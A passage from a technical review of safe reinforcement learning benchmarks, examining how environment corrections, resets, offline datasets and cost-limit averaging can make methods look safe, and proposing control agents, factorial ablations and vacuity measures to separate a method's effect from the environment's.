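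A cost for corrections doesn't always show whether the agent or the environment satisfied the constraint. The factory environment also has a cost for running a task on unavailable equipment, but it calculates this cost from the corrected action, after cancelling every task whose equipment has zero availability. If a machine is either available or not, this cost can never be positive. Ramanujam and colleagues report few equipment violations with any method and attribute this to the simplicity of the constraint, but the correction may also be part of the reason.

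The clearest case is the environment in which agents manage batteries on a power grid. No method ever violated the limits on how full the batteries could be, even at the start of training. The agents had not learned anything by then, so either the environment enforced the limits or the limits were too loose to matter.

It is also unclear whether the supply chain environment requires a safety method, because Ramanujam and colleagues did not train an agent on reward alone for comparison. All eight safety methods finished with a cost of exactly zero over ten test episodes, but their rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. The highest possible reward was 11,266, and a simple rule that reorders a fixed quantity when stock runs low earned 10,949. Violations fell during training, so the methods may have learned something about the constraints. DDPG-Lagrangian and a PID version of SAC-Lagrangian passed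 only this one of the eight main tests.

An agent can still exceed the cost limit when the environment corrects its actions, if the corrected actions add to its cost. The blending environment, where agents mix raw materials into products, scaled back or cancelled many impossible flows but still added a cost for them. The lowest cost of any method was 180, against a limit of 25.

### What happens when the protection is removed

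A safety filter does the same job as these corrections, but it is a separate program between the agent and the environment. It checks each action and replaces any that are unsafe. Ray and colleagues mention filters that choose the closest action they predict to be safe, and warn that the result can depend on how the robot's actions are represented as numbers.

Suppose a filter brakes whenever a delivery robot is about to hit a pedestrian. If the robot receives no penalty when the filter brakes, training gives it no incentive to slow down by itself. It could finish training without a single collision and then hit a pedestrian once the filter is off. Penalizing the robot for each intervention gives it an incentive to brake before the filter does.

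Removing the filter can change only the test episodes in which it replaced an action, because in the others the robot would have done the same without it. If the filter replaces actions in 3% of test episodes, removing it can add collisions in at most 3% of episodes.

The same reasoning applies to Circle2D, where the barrier at level 0 works as a filter. Eckel and colleagues trained a separate agent for each level and did not move agents between them. But SAC-Lagrangian's level 0 agents had a cost of zero in testing, so they never touched the barrier. At level 1 they would have followed the same paths from the same starts, with a cost of zero and a return of −14.47. The agents trained at level 1 were less safe, with a cost of 3.32, and their return was only slightly better, at −13.70. Training behind a barrier may therefore have taught SAC-Lagrangian's agents to stay out of the region, though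 three runs are too few to be confident.

CPO's agents would be much less predictable. At level 0 they kept pushing against the barrier, and at level 1 the same moves would have taken them into the forbidden region.

The blending environment in SafeOR-Gym would allow a similar test, because a user can choose whether it scales back impossible flows, sets them to zero, or leaves them unchanged. Ramanujam and colleagues plot training curves for different settings, but these don't show how an agent trained with correction behaves without it.

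### What free resets hide

A reset at the end of an episode undoes any damage without penalizing the agent. It returns the robot to a safe place and puts every object the robot knocked over back in position.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance in each episode of getting permanently stuck at a random moment, outside any hazard. With resets, it loses half an episode's reward on average each time it gets stuck, so its score falls by only 0.5%. Its measured cost may even improve, because a stuck robot doesn't enter any hazards. Without resets, the chance that it is still moving after n episode lengths is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 and 5% after 300.

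Lasting damage can also add little to an episode's total cost. In Safety Gym, the robot by default incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches a fragile vase or the vase is moving. The code includes an additional cost for how far a vase has been displaced, but this is set to zero. A robot that breaks a vase by knocking it away in two steps would therefore incur a cost of 2, less than a robot that spends three steps crossing a hazard zone and damages nothing.

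Hazard zones in Safety Gym have no physical effect on the robot, so it can always drive out. This gives it some practice in recovering, which an agent doesn't get if every violation ends the episode. But leaving these zones is much easier than escaping a physical hazard such as a ditch.

In planning tasks, resets also hide the consequences that follow an episode. The supply chain environment covers 30 days, and goods take one day to arrive. An order placed on the last day costs money but arrives too late to sell, and the reward formula gives no value to leftover stock. The best policy is therefore to let the stock run down towards the end. A real shop would have empty shelves on day 31, but the simulation starts a new episode with the stock restored.

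In some environments, mistakes can last for the rest of an episode. In SafeOR-Gym's power grid expansion task, an agent decides what to build over ten periods and cannot undo an investment, although the next episode begins with a new grid. DDPG-Lagrangian spent very little on construction and earned the best reward, −19, but it failed to meet demand and had a constraint cost of 689,140. CPO spent more and earned −313, with a constraint cost of zero.

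Reset-free reinforcement learning removes these restarts. The agent trains in one long run and has to continue from wherever its last attempt ended, so getting stuck is as serious a problem as it would be outside the simulator. A related proposal defines safety as reversibility, meaning that the agent can return to any state it has visited. Ray and colleagues note that some researchers train a "reverse" policy to check this.

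Reversibility is a poor general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as a kitchen robot cooking an egg, along with bad ones. Reversible actions can also be harmful, since a robot that hits someone can usually back away afterwards. Recovery still matters, and a benchmark can measure whether a robot gets back to a safe state after a violation without treating every irreversible action as unsafe.

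### When safe starts and resets are realistic

Many real systems have this kind of protection. A warehouse robot starts its shift safely at a charging station, a chemical plant has automatic shut-offs, and a factory can't use more material than it has, however large a batch the agent orders. If the deployed system has the same starting procedure and filter as the simulation, testing the agent without them would not measure the safety of the deployed system. The safety result then applies to the agent and its protections together, and it holds only while those protections work.

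Operators also rescue and restart real robots, but this takes labor. Eckel and colleagues take SAC-Lagrangian from a 2020 paper on teaching a real robot to walk with minimal human effort. That goal matters only because someone has to look after the robot while it learns. If each of 100 delivery robots had a 1% chance of getting stuck during a period as long as one episode, operators would have to rescue about one robot per period. That may be acceptable for a company with staff nearby but impossible for robots on the seabed. Neither the average cost nor the cost rate includes these rescues.

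## Offline datasets that already contain safe behaviour

Starting states, resets and physics can keep an agent safe while it acts. An offline agent learns only from recorded episodes and doesn't act until the final test, so offline learning suits systems that are too dangerous to experiment with. For example, a hospital can't let an untrained program try out doses, but it has records of the doses doctors gave and what happened next.

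If the recorded behaviour was mostly safe, a program that copies it may meet the cost limit without using the costs. Whether this happens depends on dataset coverage, meaning which combinations of states, actions, rewards and costs appear in the data, and how often.

### How safe behaviour got into DSRL

For the robot tasks in DSRL, the offline suite from 2023, Liu and colleagues produced the data in three steps:

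1. They trained agents with seven online safety methods, including CPO, FOCOPS and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit as training went on.
2. They recorded episodes during this training, and kept the policies fairly random so that the agents would continue to try different behaviour.
3. They merged the recordings, plotted each episode by its total reward and total cost, and removed episodes from the most crowded parts of the plot.

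For the driving tasks, they recorded a standard rule-based driver model and varied how aggressively it drove.

An offline method tested on the robot data can therefore pass by recovering what an online safety method had already learned. The thinning in step 3 partly offsets this. A well-trained safe agent produces many similar episodes, so thinning probably removes a lot of them and gives more weight to unusual ones. As a result, DSRL likely contains a larger share of unsafe episodes than the logs of a system in normal use.

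Some of the safe episodes were also lucky. In the Goal task, the random layout sometimes leaves a clear path from the robot to the goal, so the robot earns a high reward with zero cost by driving straight ahead. An agent that copies such an episode learns nothing about avoiding hazards.

Every episode in the dataset for Bullet-Safety-Gym's CarRun task counts as safe under the loosest of the three cost limits that Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses for that task. That limit is 40, which is also the highest cost of any episode in the dataset.

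### Copying everything

Behaviour cloning trains a policy π to give high probability to the recorded actions. It maximises

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

over all the recorded steps, where aₜ is the action taken in state sₜ. Rewards and costs don't appear in the formula.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use a simple corridor to show how copying recorded behaviour affects safety. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action with a cost of 0 and a risky one with a cost of 1. Suppose 20% of the recorded episodes come from an expert who always chooses the safe action, and the rest from an agent that chooses it 70% of the time. The safe action then makes up 76% of the data. The state shows only how far along the corridor the agent is, so a policy cloned from this data can't separate the expert's steps from the other agent's and chooses the safe action 76% of the time.

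In a corridor of ten steps, about 22% of the recorded episodes have no cost, but a policy cloned from all the episodes finishes without cost only 6% of the time. Its average cost is 2.4, the same as in the data. It would therefore meet an average cost limit of 3, even though it ignores cost, but not a limit of zero. A policy cloned only from the episodes without cost would meet both limits.

Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of clone on DSRL, one on all the data and one on only the episodes within the limit. They compared them with five specialised methods:

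- CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs.
- BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline algorithms.
- CPQ penalises actions that are unsafe or unlike those in the data.
- COptiDICE reweights the data towards behaviour with high reward and acceptable cost.

The table shows the number of passes among the 23 tasks in their main results. A pass is a score below 1 on DSRL's average over three limits.

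| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (15 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (5) | MetaDrive (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all data | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone of safe data | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| CDT | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| CPQ | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 1 | 0 |

On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the clone that ignored cost passed as often as CDT, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE, and more often than CPQ and BEAR-Lag. It passed six tasks, the four Push tasks and the level 1 Goal tasks for the Point and Car robots. All seven methods passed the level 1 Push task with both robots, so those two tasks can't be used to rank the methods on safety, though they can still be used to rank them on reward. Reward scores on the Car version ranged from −0.03 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards on record.

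On the other tasks, the data did not make every agent safe. The clone trained on all the data failed on all eight of the Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks in the main results, and on the half-cheetah's speed-limit task its cost was 13.1 times the limit. The half-cheetah data contained safe running, but the agent needed the costs to find it. CDT, which used them, learned from the same data and finished with a cost of 0.01 times the limit and a reward of 1.0.

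The clone of all data passed seven of the 38 tasks, the same six plus CarRun. The clone of safe data passed 31. Liu and colleagues' results show it exceeding the limit on the other seven, reaching more than three times the limit in the worst case, although they write that it stayed under the limit on every task. Copying only the safe episodes still produced more safe policies than any of the specialised methods in 2023.

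CPQ and BEAR-Lag passed all three MetaDrive driving tasks, but their cars did about as badly as the worst recorded drive. CPQ's rewards were between −0.05 and −0.08, and BEAR-Lag's were between 0 and 0.02.

### How an average over three limits hides failures

For Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the three limits are 20, 40 and 80. An agent with the same cost C at all three gets a score of

(C/20 + C/40 + C/80) / 3 ≈ 0.029 · C

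so it counts as safe whenever its cost is below about 34.3. An agent with a constant cost of 34 exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. Its three ratios are 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43, which average 0.99, so it passes. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks, where the limits are 10, 20 and 40, the boundary is about 17.1.

The policy cloned from all the data is not given the cost limit, so its cost should be the same at all three limits (20, 40 and 80), and dividing its score by 0.029 gives a good estimate of that cost. The estimates are 11 and 12 for the level 1 Goal and Push tasks with the Car robot, 21 for the level 1 Push task with the Point robot, and between 31 and 33 for the three other tasks it passed. It would therefore have passed two of the 15 tasks at a limit of 20, eight at 40 and twelve at 80, none of which matches the published count of six.

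Liu and colleagues averaged results over limits to reward methods that can adapt to different safety requirements. That is a good reason, but reporting the result at each limit would show more directly whether a method adapts.

Two later papers use a single limit per task, and in both the clone trained on all the data does much worse. Haroon and Fleming trained it on 15 tasks with limits of 20 or 25, and it passed two. The stricter limits explain only part of the change, because four of its six earlier passes were on Push tasks, which Haroon and Fleming didn't use. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, set limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two suites, and their clone failed all 26 tasks. With the same costs, it would have passed nine under the three-limit average.

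Whether the data is safe enough to copy therefore depends on the cost limit, just as a loose limit can let an agent trained on reward alone satisfy the constraint. For example, the cloned policy's cost in CarRun was about 0.7 in Haroon and Fleming's experiments, 6 in Liu and colleagues' and 9 in Keswani and colleagues'. All three would meet a limit of 10, but only the first would meet a limit of 5.

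### Certifying a training set with 200 labels

The clone of safe data needs to know whether each episode was within the limit. Haroon and Fleming wanted to select safe episodes with much less information and to give a statistical guarantee about the selection. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A labeller compares 1,000 pairs of clips, each 30 steps long, and says which clip in each pair is safer. A neural network learns from these comparisons to give every state a safety score.
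2. Each recorded episode gets the average score of its states.
3. The labeller looks at 200 randomly chosen episodes and says whether each one exceeded the cost limit.
4. A statistical test uses these 200 labels to decide how many of the highest-scoring episodes to keep. It starts with the top 15% and continues in steps of five percentage points, up to the top 70%, until a selection fails the test.
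5. A policy clones the last selection that passed. For the main results, Haroon and Fleming first discard the half of a certified selection with the lower rewards.

The test in step 4 calculates how likely the labels would be if more than 25% of the selected episodes were unsafe. Suppose the dataset has 2,000 episodes, 200 of them labelled. The top 15% is 300 episodes, of which about 30 will be labelled. If more than a quarter of the 300 were unsafe, we would expect at least about eight unsafe episodes among those 30, and the chance of finding four or fewer would be under 10%. The selection therefore passes if the labeller found at most four.

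If even the top 15% fails, the procedure keeps a share of the data equal to a cautious estimate of the fraction of episodes that are safe, and reports the selection as uncertified.

Haroon and Fleming prove that

Pr[the procedure issues a certificate and more than 25% of the selection is unsafe] ≤ 0.1

More than 10% of certificates can be wrong. Over 2,000 repeats of the labelling for each trained score, the half-cheetah data received a certificate in 24% of draws and a wrong one in 4.7%, so about one certificate in five was wrong. The level 1 Goal task with the Point robot received a certificate in 65% of draws, and only 7% of those certificates were wrong, so a certificate is more trustworthy on a dataset that usually gets one.

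The experiments used 15 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 20 for the five speed-limit tasks and 25 for the ten navigation tasks. Haroon and Fleming repeated the main procedure and its controls with five random seeds. The procedure certified policies on only four tasks: the half-cheetah, the walker, and the level 1 Goal task with each of the two robots. The selected policies met the cost limit on twelve tasks, so on eight of those the policies were safe but uncertified.

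### What the controls show about the data

Haroon and Fleming also selected episodes in other ways to test whether the safety score was responsible. Their random, high-reward and low-reward selections each had as many episodes as there were safe episodes in the dataset. The table compares these clones with results from other kinds of training data and from three specialised methods.

| Training data or method | Tasks within the limit, out of 15 |
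|---|---|
| Clone of all data | 2 |
| Clone of randomly selected episodes | 1 |
| Clone of the highest-reward episodes | 0 |
| Clone of the lowest-reward episodes | 8 |
| Clone of safe segments from all episodes | 2 |
| Clone of all safe episodes, using a label for each | 12 |
| Haroon and Fleming's procedure | 12 |
| CDT, with its target cost equal to the limit | 5 |
| CPQ | 4 |
| COptiDICE | 2 |

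Clones trained on random selections of the data failed on 14 of the 15 tasks, so the data alone isn't safe enough for a clone to meet these limits. The exception was the level 1 Goal task with the Car robot. The clone trained on all the data also passed that task, so a pass there isn't evidence that the safety score helped.

The lowest-reward episodes are a tougher comparison. High rewards tend to come with high costs in this data, so a method could look safe simply by favouring episodes in which little happened. This explains some passes but not all. With the swimmer, the clone of low-reward episodes had a reward of 4, compared with 120 for the clone of all data, and a cost of 1. With the half-cheetah, the selected episodes had an average cost of 40, but the clone trained on them had a cost of 109. Haroon and Fleming suggest that low-reward episodes are too incoherent to copy, so a clone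 reproduces neither their rewards nor their costs.

The policy cloned from safe segments had more information than the paper's own procedure but passed only two tasks. An unsafe episode contains many safe segments, including the approach to a hazard. A policy cloned from those segments learns to approach the hazard but not to turn away in time. Keeping whole safe episodes preserves both the approach and the turn away.

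Keeping whole episodes matters much more than how the procedure scores them. When Haroon and Fleming trained a simple classifier on the 200 labels alone, without the 1,000 comparisons, the episodes it selected produced safe policies on 11 tasks. Giving it the exact cost of each of the 200 episodes instead of a yes-or-no label raised this to 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Safe and unsafe episodes are evidently easy to tell apart in these datasets. The comparisons are still useful because they leave all 200 labels free for the test in step 4.

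The benchmark's own cost function, not a person, also supplied every comparison and label, and step 1 drew its pairs from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the data. Choosing pairs this way requires a cost ranking of all the episodes, which someone without a cost function wouldn't have. The procedure therefore needs more information than the 1,000 comparisons and 200 labels suggest. But the classifier did almost as well without the comparisons, so this probably made little difference to how many policies were safe.

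### Safe data does not guarantee a safe policy

The certificate limits the share of unsafe episodes in the training set, but does not directly limit the cost of the policy trained on that set. For the swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the clone's average cost was 59, almost three times the limit. A larger selection from the same ranking produced a clone with a cost of 15. The smaller selection probably gave the clone too little to learn from.

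A training set of only safe episodes can also produce an unsafe policy. The clone trained on all the safe episodes still failed on the swimmer and on the level 2 Button and Circle tasks with the Point robot. Its costs on the Button and Circle tasks were 33 and 44, against a limit of 25. Haroon and Fleming's procedure failed on the same three tasks.

Policies that pass on average still exceed the limit in some episodes. Haroon and Fleming pooled the test episodes from all 15 tasks and calculated an upper bound on the chance that an episode exceeds its limit. The bound was 22% for their procedure, 24% for the clone of all safe episodes and 63% for the clone of all data.

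CDT shows most clearly that changing the data can make a method safe. On the eight Goal and Button tasks, CDT exceeded the limit however low Haroon and Fleming set its target cost. On the level 1 Goal task with the Car robot, for example, its actual cost was 38 with a target of 25 and 41 with a target of 5. They then trained CDT on certified selections from the four tasks that had them, using three selections per task and three runs per selection. All 36 runs met the limit.

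Only two of those four tasks were among the eight that CDT had failed. The table gives the results for these two. The last column is for Haroon and Fleming's clones of the certified data, before they discard its lower-reward half.

| Level 1 Goal task | CDT, all data: reward (cost) | CDT, certified data: reward (cost) | Clone, certified data: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 26.1 (36.9) | 7.5 (6.8) | 8.5 (8.4) |
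| Point | 20.2 (36.8) | 5.2 (5.4) | 7.5 (8.8) |

CDT became safe but lost more than 70% of its reward and did no better than a simple clone. Its safety on these two tasks came from the selection. When Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40% of a selection to be unsafe, they could also certify the level 2 Goal tasks. However, CDT then exceeded the limit on at least one selection for every Goal task. Neither test included the four Button tasks, so it is unknown whether certified data would make CDT safe on them.

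### The Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks

Haroon and Fleming also ran the procedure on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks without changing any settings, under a cost limit of 10. All five policies passed. CarRun received a certificate with every seed, DroneRun with one seed out of five, and the other three tasks with none. The clone of all data and the clones of random selections failed on every task except CarRun.

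On CarRun, the safest policy was cloned from all the data, ignoring the costs. It earned a reward of 565 with a cost of 0.7. The clone of the selected data earned 472 with a cost of 5.5. CDT, which uses the costs, earned 570 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 11.8.

DroneRun had the opposite problem. The policy cloned from all the data earned a reward of 383 with a cost of 36.5. Selection reduced the cost to zero, but it also reduced the reward to 42. The procedure cannot detect that the drone has almost stopped doing the task. CDT earned 402 with a cost of 2.9, so the data was enough to learn a policy that was both safe and useful.

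With a target cost of 2 instead of 10, CDT met the limit on all five tasks and earned more reward than the selected-data clones on each. Haroon and Fleming found this target by testing several in the simulator, which a user with only recorded data couldn't do. Still, the results show that a specialised method can achieve more than data selection alone.

### What happens when safe episodes are missing

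If a method's safety comes from the data, removing safe episodes should make the method less safe. DSRL includes filters for such experiments. One discards high-reward episodes from the lower half of the cost range, so high rewards appear only with high costs. Liu and colleagues call the result a "tempting" dataset. Another filter discards high-reward episodes from the upper half of the cost range.

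On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the tempting datasets usually led to policies with high rewards and high costs. Removing the high-reward, high-cost episodes tended to make the policies safer. The learning methods stayed the same, so the change in safety came from the data. But the tempting datasets still contain safe episodes with low rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what the methods would do without safe examples.

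Other filters change the amount of data and the accuracy of its labels. Most methods had lower costs when trained on more of the data, although the amount made little difference to CDT. When Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's costs on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks rose sharply and its rewards fell.

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, ran a related test on their method, TraC. It divides the data into desirable episodes, which are safe and have high rewards, and undesirable ones, which are unsafe or have low rewards. It then trains the policy to make the former more likely and the latter less likely. When trained on only the undesirable episodes, the policy usually earned very little reward, and its safety cost was very high on Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle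 task with the ant. Training on only the desirable episodes gave high rewards and fairly low cost, but using both sets worked best.

Showing the policy what to avoid was therefore not enough to teach it what to do instead. But the test did not fully remove the safe episodes. TraC starts from a policy cloned from the entire dataset and measures every change against that clone, so the desirable episodes still influenced the final policy even when the second stage left them out.

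TraC depends on the initial cloning. When Gong and colleagues left it out, TraC's average cost on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71 times the limit, and its average reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12. The full method also improves greatly on the clone of all data, which had an average cost of 3.36 times the limit on these tasks.

Only 11% of the hopper's recorded episodes are within the cost limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming's clone had a cost of about 20 when they kept only the 11% of episodes with the highest safety scores. The cost rose to 60 when they kept the top 25%, most of which were necessarily unsafe.

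They also removed safe or unsafe episodes from nine datasets to create 198 versions with different proportions of each. The procedure almost never issued a certificate when more than 25% of the highest-scoring episodes were unsafe. They did not train new policies on these versions, so the experiment tests how reliably the procedure withholds certificates but doesn't show how unsafe the resulting policies would be.

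### What specialised methods add

A policy cloned from safe data is hard to beat on safety but often earns little reward, so a specialised method can improve on it by earning more reward at the same level of safety. The table compares TraC with this cloned policy, using averages over all 38 DSRL tasks and the three-limit score.

| Suite | Clone of safe data: reward (cost) | TraC: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|
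| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 (0.75) | 0.40 (0.92) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.52 (0.82) | 0.61 (0.52) |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 (0.58) | 0.53 (0.55) |

TraC's advantage is largest in the driving tasks, where it earned nearly three times the reward at almost the same cost. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, it achieved higher reward and lower cost. On Safety-Gymnasium, the small gain in reward came with a higher cost, so TraC may only have used more of the cost the limits allowed. These results are averaged over both tasks and limits, so an average cost below 1 doesn't mean that TraC passed every task. It passed all the driving and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but not all the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

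CDT also earned more reward than Haroon and Fleming's procedure on all five tasks where it met the cost limit, from 2% more with the walker to 46% more with the hopper. On the other ten tasks, CDT earned higher rewards but exceeded the limit.

Keswani and colleagues' stricter limits are a better test of what a method adds, because a policy trained to imitate all the data fails every task in their comparison. Only FISOR, an earlier method, and FOCAL, their own, passed all 26 tasks. Both estimate which states still allow the agent to avoid every future violation. They seek reward in those states and try to reduce violations everywhere else. FOCAL's average reward was 0.47 on Safety-Gymnasium and 0.54 on Bullet-Safety-Gym, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for FISOR. On MetaDrive, the two were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.36.

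These results are strong evidence that the two methods do more than copy the data. It is harder to say how much they improve on simply selecting good data, because Keswani and colleagues did not include a policy cloned from safe data. The strict limits also suit FISOR and FOCAL, which treat any cost as a violation, while methods such as CDT aim for a total cost just under the limit.

In some of the passes, the robot did hardly anything useful. On the two Button tasks with the Car robot, FOCAL's rewards were −0.01 and 0.00, and FISOR's were −0.02 and 0.01, on a scale where 0 is the lowest episode reward in the dataset. Haroon and Fleming's procedure had the same problem in two of its twelve passes. Both were on Button tasks, where the robot earns reward by moving towards the buttons and pressing them, and its total reward was negative.

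## Tests that separate the method's effect from the environment's

To separate a safety method's effect from the effects of the environment and the data, researchers can run the same test on agents whose behaviour they already understand, or change one part of the method or the environment and retrain an agent.

### Control agents

Four simple controls detect many of the unearned passes described so far. Each runs in the same environment and under the same cost limit as the method being tested.

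| Control | What it means if the control meets the cost limit |
|---|---|
| Motionless agent | Doing nothing is enough, so a pass says little unless the reward is also well above the motionless agent's |
| Random agent | Meeting the limit takes no training, perhaps because episodes end early or the environment blocks violations |
| Unconstrained baseline | Learning the task is enough to meet the limit |
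| Clone of all the offline data | The recorded behaviour is safe enough to copy |

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. This is a fault in how the benchmark scores agents. Some requests should be refused, and the benchmark mainly checks whether the customer database ends up in the correct state. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

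The same control would change how some safe reinforcement learning results look. When Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero on the level 2 Push task, eight of the eleven methods they compared had a negative average reward with the Point robot, and eight did with the Car robot. As on the Goal task, a motionless robot would have done better than those methods.

For a legged robot, "motionless" can mean applying no force at the joints or standing still. A hopper that applies no force collapses and ends the episode, while one that stands still has to balance and collects its bonus for staying upright. Both are worth reporting, as the scores for an immediate fall and for idleness.

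The unconstrained baseline should use the same learning algorithm as the safety method. On CRAX's easiest Humanoid Height task, for example, unconstrained PPO met the cost limit but unconstrained SAC exceeded it. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian both met it. SAC-Lagrangian's result is therefore evidence that its safety method worked, but PPO-Lagrangian's is not, because PPO met the limit without a safety method.

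For offline data, comparing a specialised method with the clone shows what the method adds. In Haroon and Fleming's experiments, COptiDICE met the cost limit on two tasks but earned 23% to 36% less reward on them than the clone of all the data. The clone also met the limit on one of these tasks, level 1 Goal with the Car robot, so meeting it there did not require giving up that reward. CPQ met the limit on four tasks, but its reward collapsed on three of them, which a comparison with a motionless agent would also have revealed.

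### Changing the method and one environment feature together

Controls can show that a safety method was unnecessary. When the method and the environment both matter, a researcher needs an ablation to measure their contributions, which means removing one part, retraining the agent and comparing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that even a clean ablation measures only what a part contributes on that benchmark, and does not show that the parts work independently. If two parts help only in combination, for example, each would look useless when added alone.

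The solution is to test every combination. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches an obstacle. A researcher trains agents with and without a safety method, and with and without a rule that ends a training episode at the first contact. The researcher then tests all of them in episodes that last 1,000 steps whatever happens. The average costs might look like this:

| | Training episodes continue after contact | Training episodes end at contact |
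|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100 | 40 |
| Safety method | 50 | 20 |

All four groups need the same test, because termination affects the measurement as well as the training.

The method and the rule together reduce the cost by 80, from 100 to 20. By itself, the method reduces it by 50 and the rule by 60, which adds up to 110. The difference is the interaction:

(100 − 50) − (40 − 20) = 30

The method and the rule each prevent some contacts that the other would also prevent. One fair way to divide the credit is to average each one's cost reduction with and without the other. The method reduces the cost by 50 without the rule and by 20 with it, for an average of 35. The rule's average is 45, so the two averages add up to the total reduction of 80.

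Comparing only the first and last of these agents would attribute the full reduction of 80 to the method, but the reduction would be 20 if both the baseline and the method were trained with the termination rule. With a cost limit of 25, only the agent with both the method and the rule would pass.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether the researcher measures it using differences or ratios. The safety method halves the cost whether or not episodes end at contact, so there is no interaction in ratios. Publishing all four averages lets readers calculate both.

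A robot arm study shows how large an interaction can be. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach a target past two pillars. The controller received no information about the pillars' size or current position. Hao added a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar, trained the arm with pillars 3 centimetres in radius, then tested it with thicker ones. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the target without a collision, averaged over 30 training runs.

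| | Radius 3 cm, as in training | Radius 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| With the proximity penalty | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Without it | 92.5% | 9.5% |

The penalty made a difference of 1.8 percentage points with the original pillars, which could easily be chance, and 79.9 points with the thickest ones. The arm without the penalty had learned to pass about 1 centimetre from the pillars, while the arm with it kept almost 5 centimetres away. Testing only at the training size would have missed nearly all of the method's effect.

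Hao's method also included a penalty for passing above the pillars, so Hao trained another group with only that penalty. That group succeeded in 7.5% of attempts with the thickest pillars, which shows that the horizontal penalty was responsible for the method's effect. Making the collision penalty 50 times larger raised success only from 9.5% to 18.0%.

Ending episodes at a collision nearly spoiled the comparison. In early trials with this rule, the arm trained without the proximity penalty ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes. As in the tasks with negative rewards discussed earlier, the likely reason is that a collision stopped further negative rewards, and its penalty equaled only four steps of the fixed time penalty. Hao therefore let the simulated arm pass through the pillars and penalized it for each step inside one. Hao points out that the comparison would otherwise have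 measured the failure to learn of the arm without the proximity penalty.

A comparison of this kind is fair only if everything else stays the same. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which compares agents trained with and without a safety filter, specifies that both must have the same starting states and termination conditions. Researchers can also vary the starting states deliberately. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) widened the range of starting states while keeping the physics fixed. Simulated robots learned faster from a narrow range, but a wide range produced more robust policies.

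The number of combinations doubles with each two-option feature, so a method, a termination rule, a choice of starting states and a type of reset give 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) varied four components of a coding agent and tested a carefully chosen half of the combinations. This design separates the effect of each component from the interactions between pairs, but it can't separate all of those interactions from each other. Here, the interaction between method and termination would be indistinguishable from the one between starting states and resets. If the interaction between method and termination is the main question, a researcher would learn more from testing all four combinations of those two features than from testing the selected eight.

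### Requirements that never come into play

An agent can also satisfy a safety requirement because the situation the requirement covers never arises. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A robot that never meets a pedestrian obeys every rule about pedestrians, and neither its cost nor its reward shows that the rules were never tested. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) develops a way to measure vacuous satisfaction in trained agents.

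Bacchiani writes requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. F means "at some point", G means "at every step", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The main example uses FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds a square called "act" and another called "reset", and requires:

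F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The agent must reach the goal, never enter a hole, and visit the reset square at some point after any visit to the act square. The last requirement could represent a rule that a robot must lock any door it opens.

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the act square and later the reset square. The other avoids the act square, so the reset clause is true only because nothing triggered it. Both routes satisfy the formula and earn the same reward.

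To tell them apart, Bacchiani makes the reset square impossible to reach in the formula, which turns the reset clause into "never visit the act square". The route that avoids that square still satisfies the formula, so the reset clause did no work there. The other route now fails, so the clause mattered. The vacuity score of a policy π for a clause ψ is

V(π) = 1 − Pr[ψ mattered | the episode satisfied the formula]

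A policy that crosses the act square in 30% of its successful episodes, and resets each time, scores 0.7. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

A high score could be the learner's choice or the environment's doing. The environmental floor distinguishes these by giving the lowest vacuity that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve:

V_min(η) = the lowest V(π) among all policies that satisfy the formula with probability at least η

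If a policy's vacuity and the floor are both 1, no successful policy could have exercised the clause. In FrozenLake the floor is 0 because a route across the act square works just as well, so a policy that avoids the square could have crossed it and still succeeded.

Bacchiani's third measure compares a policy with others that perform equally well. The matched-reference excess is

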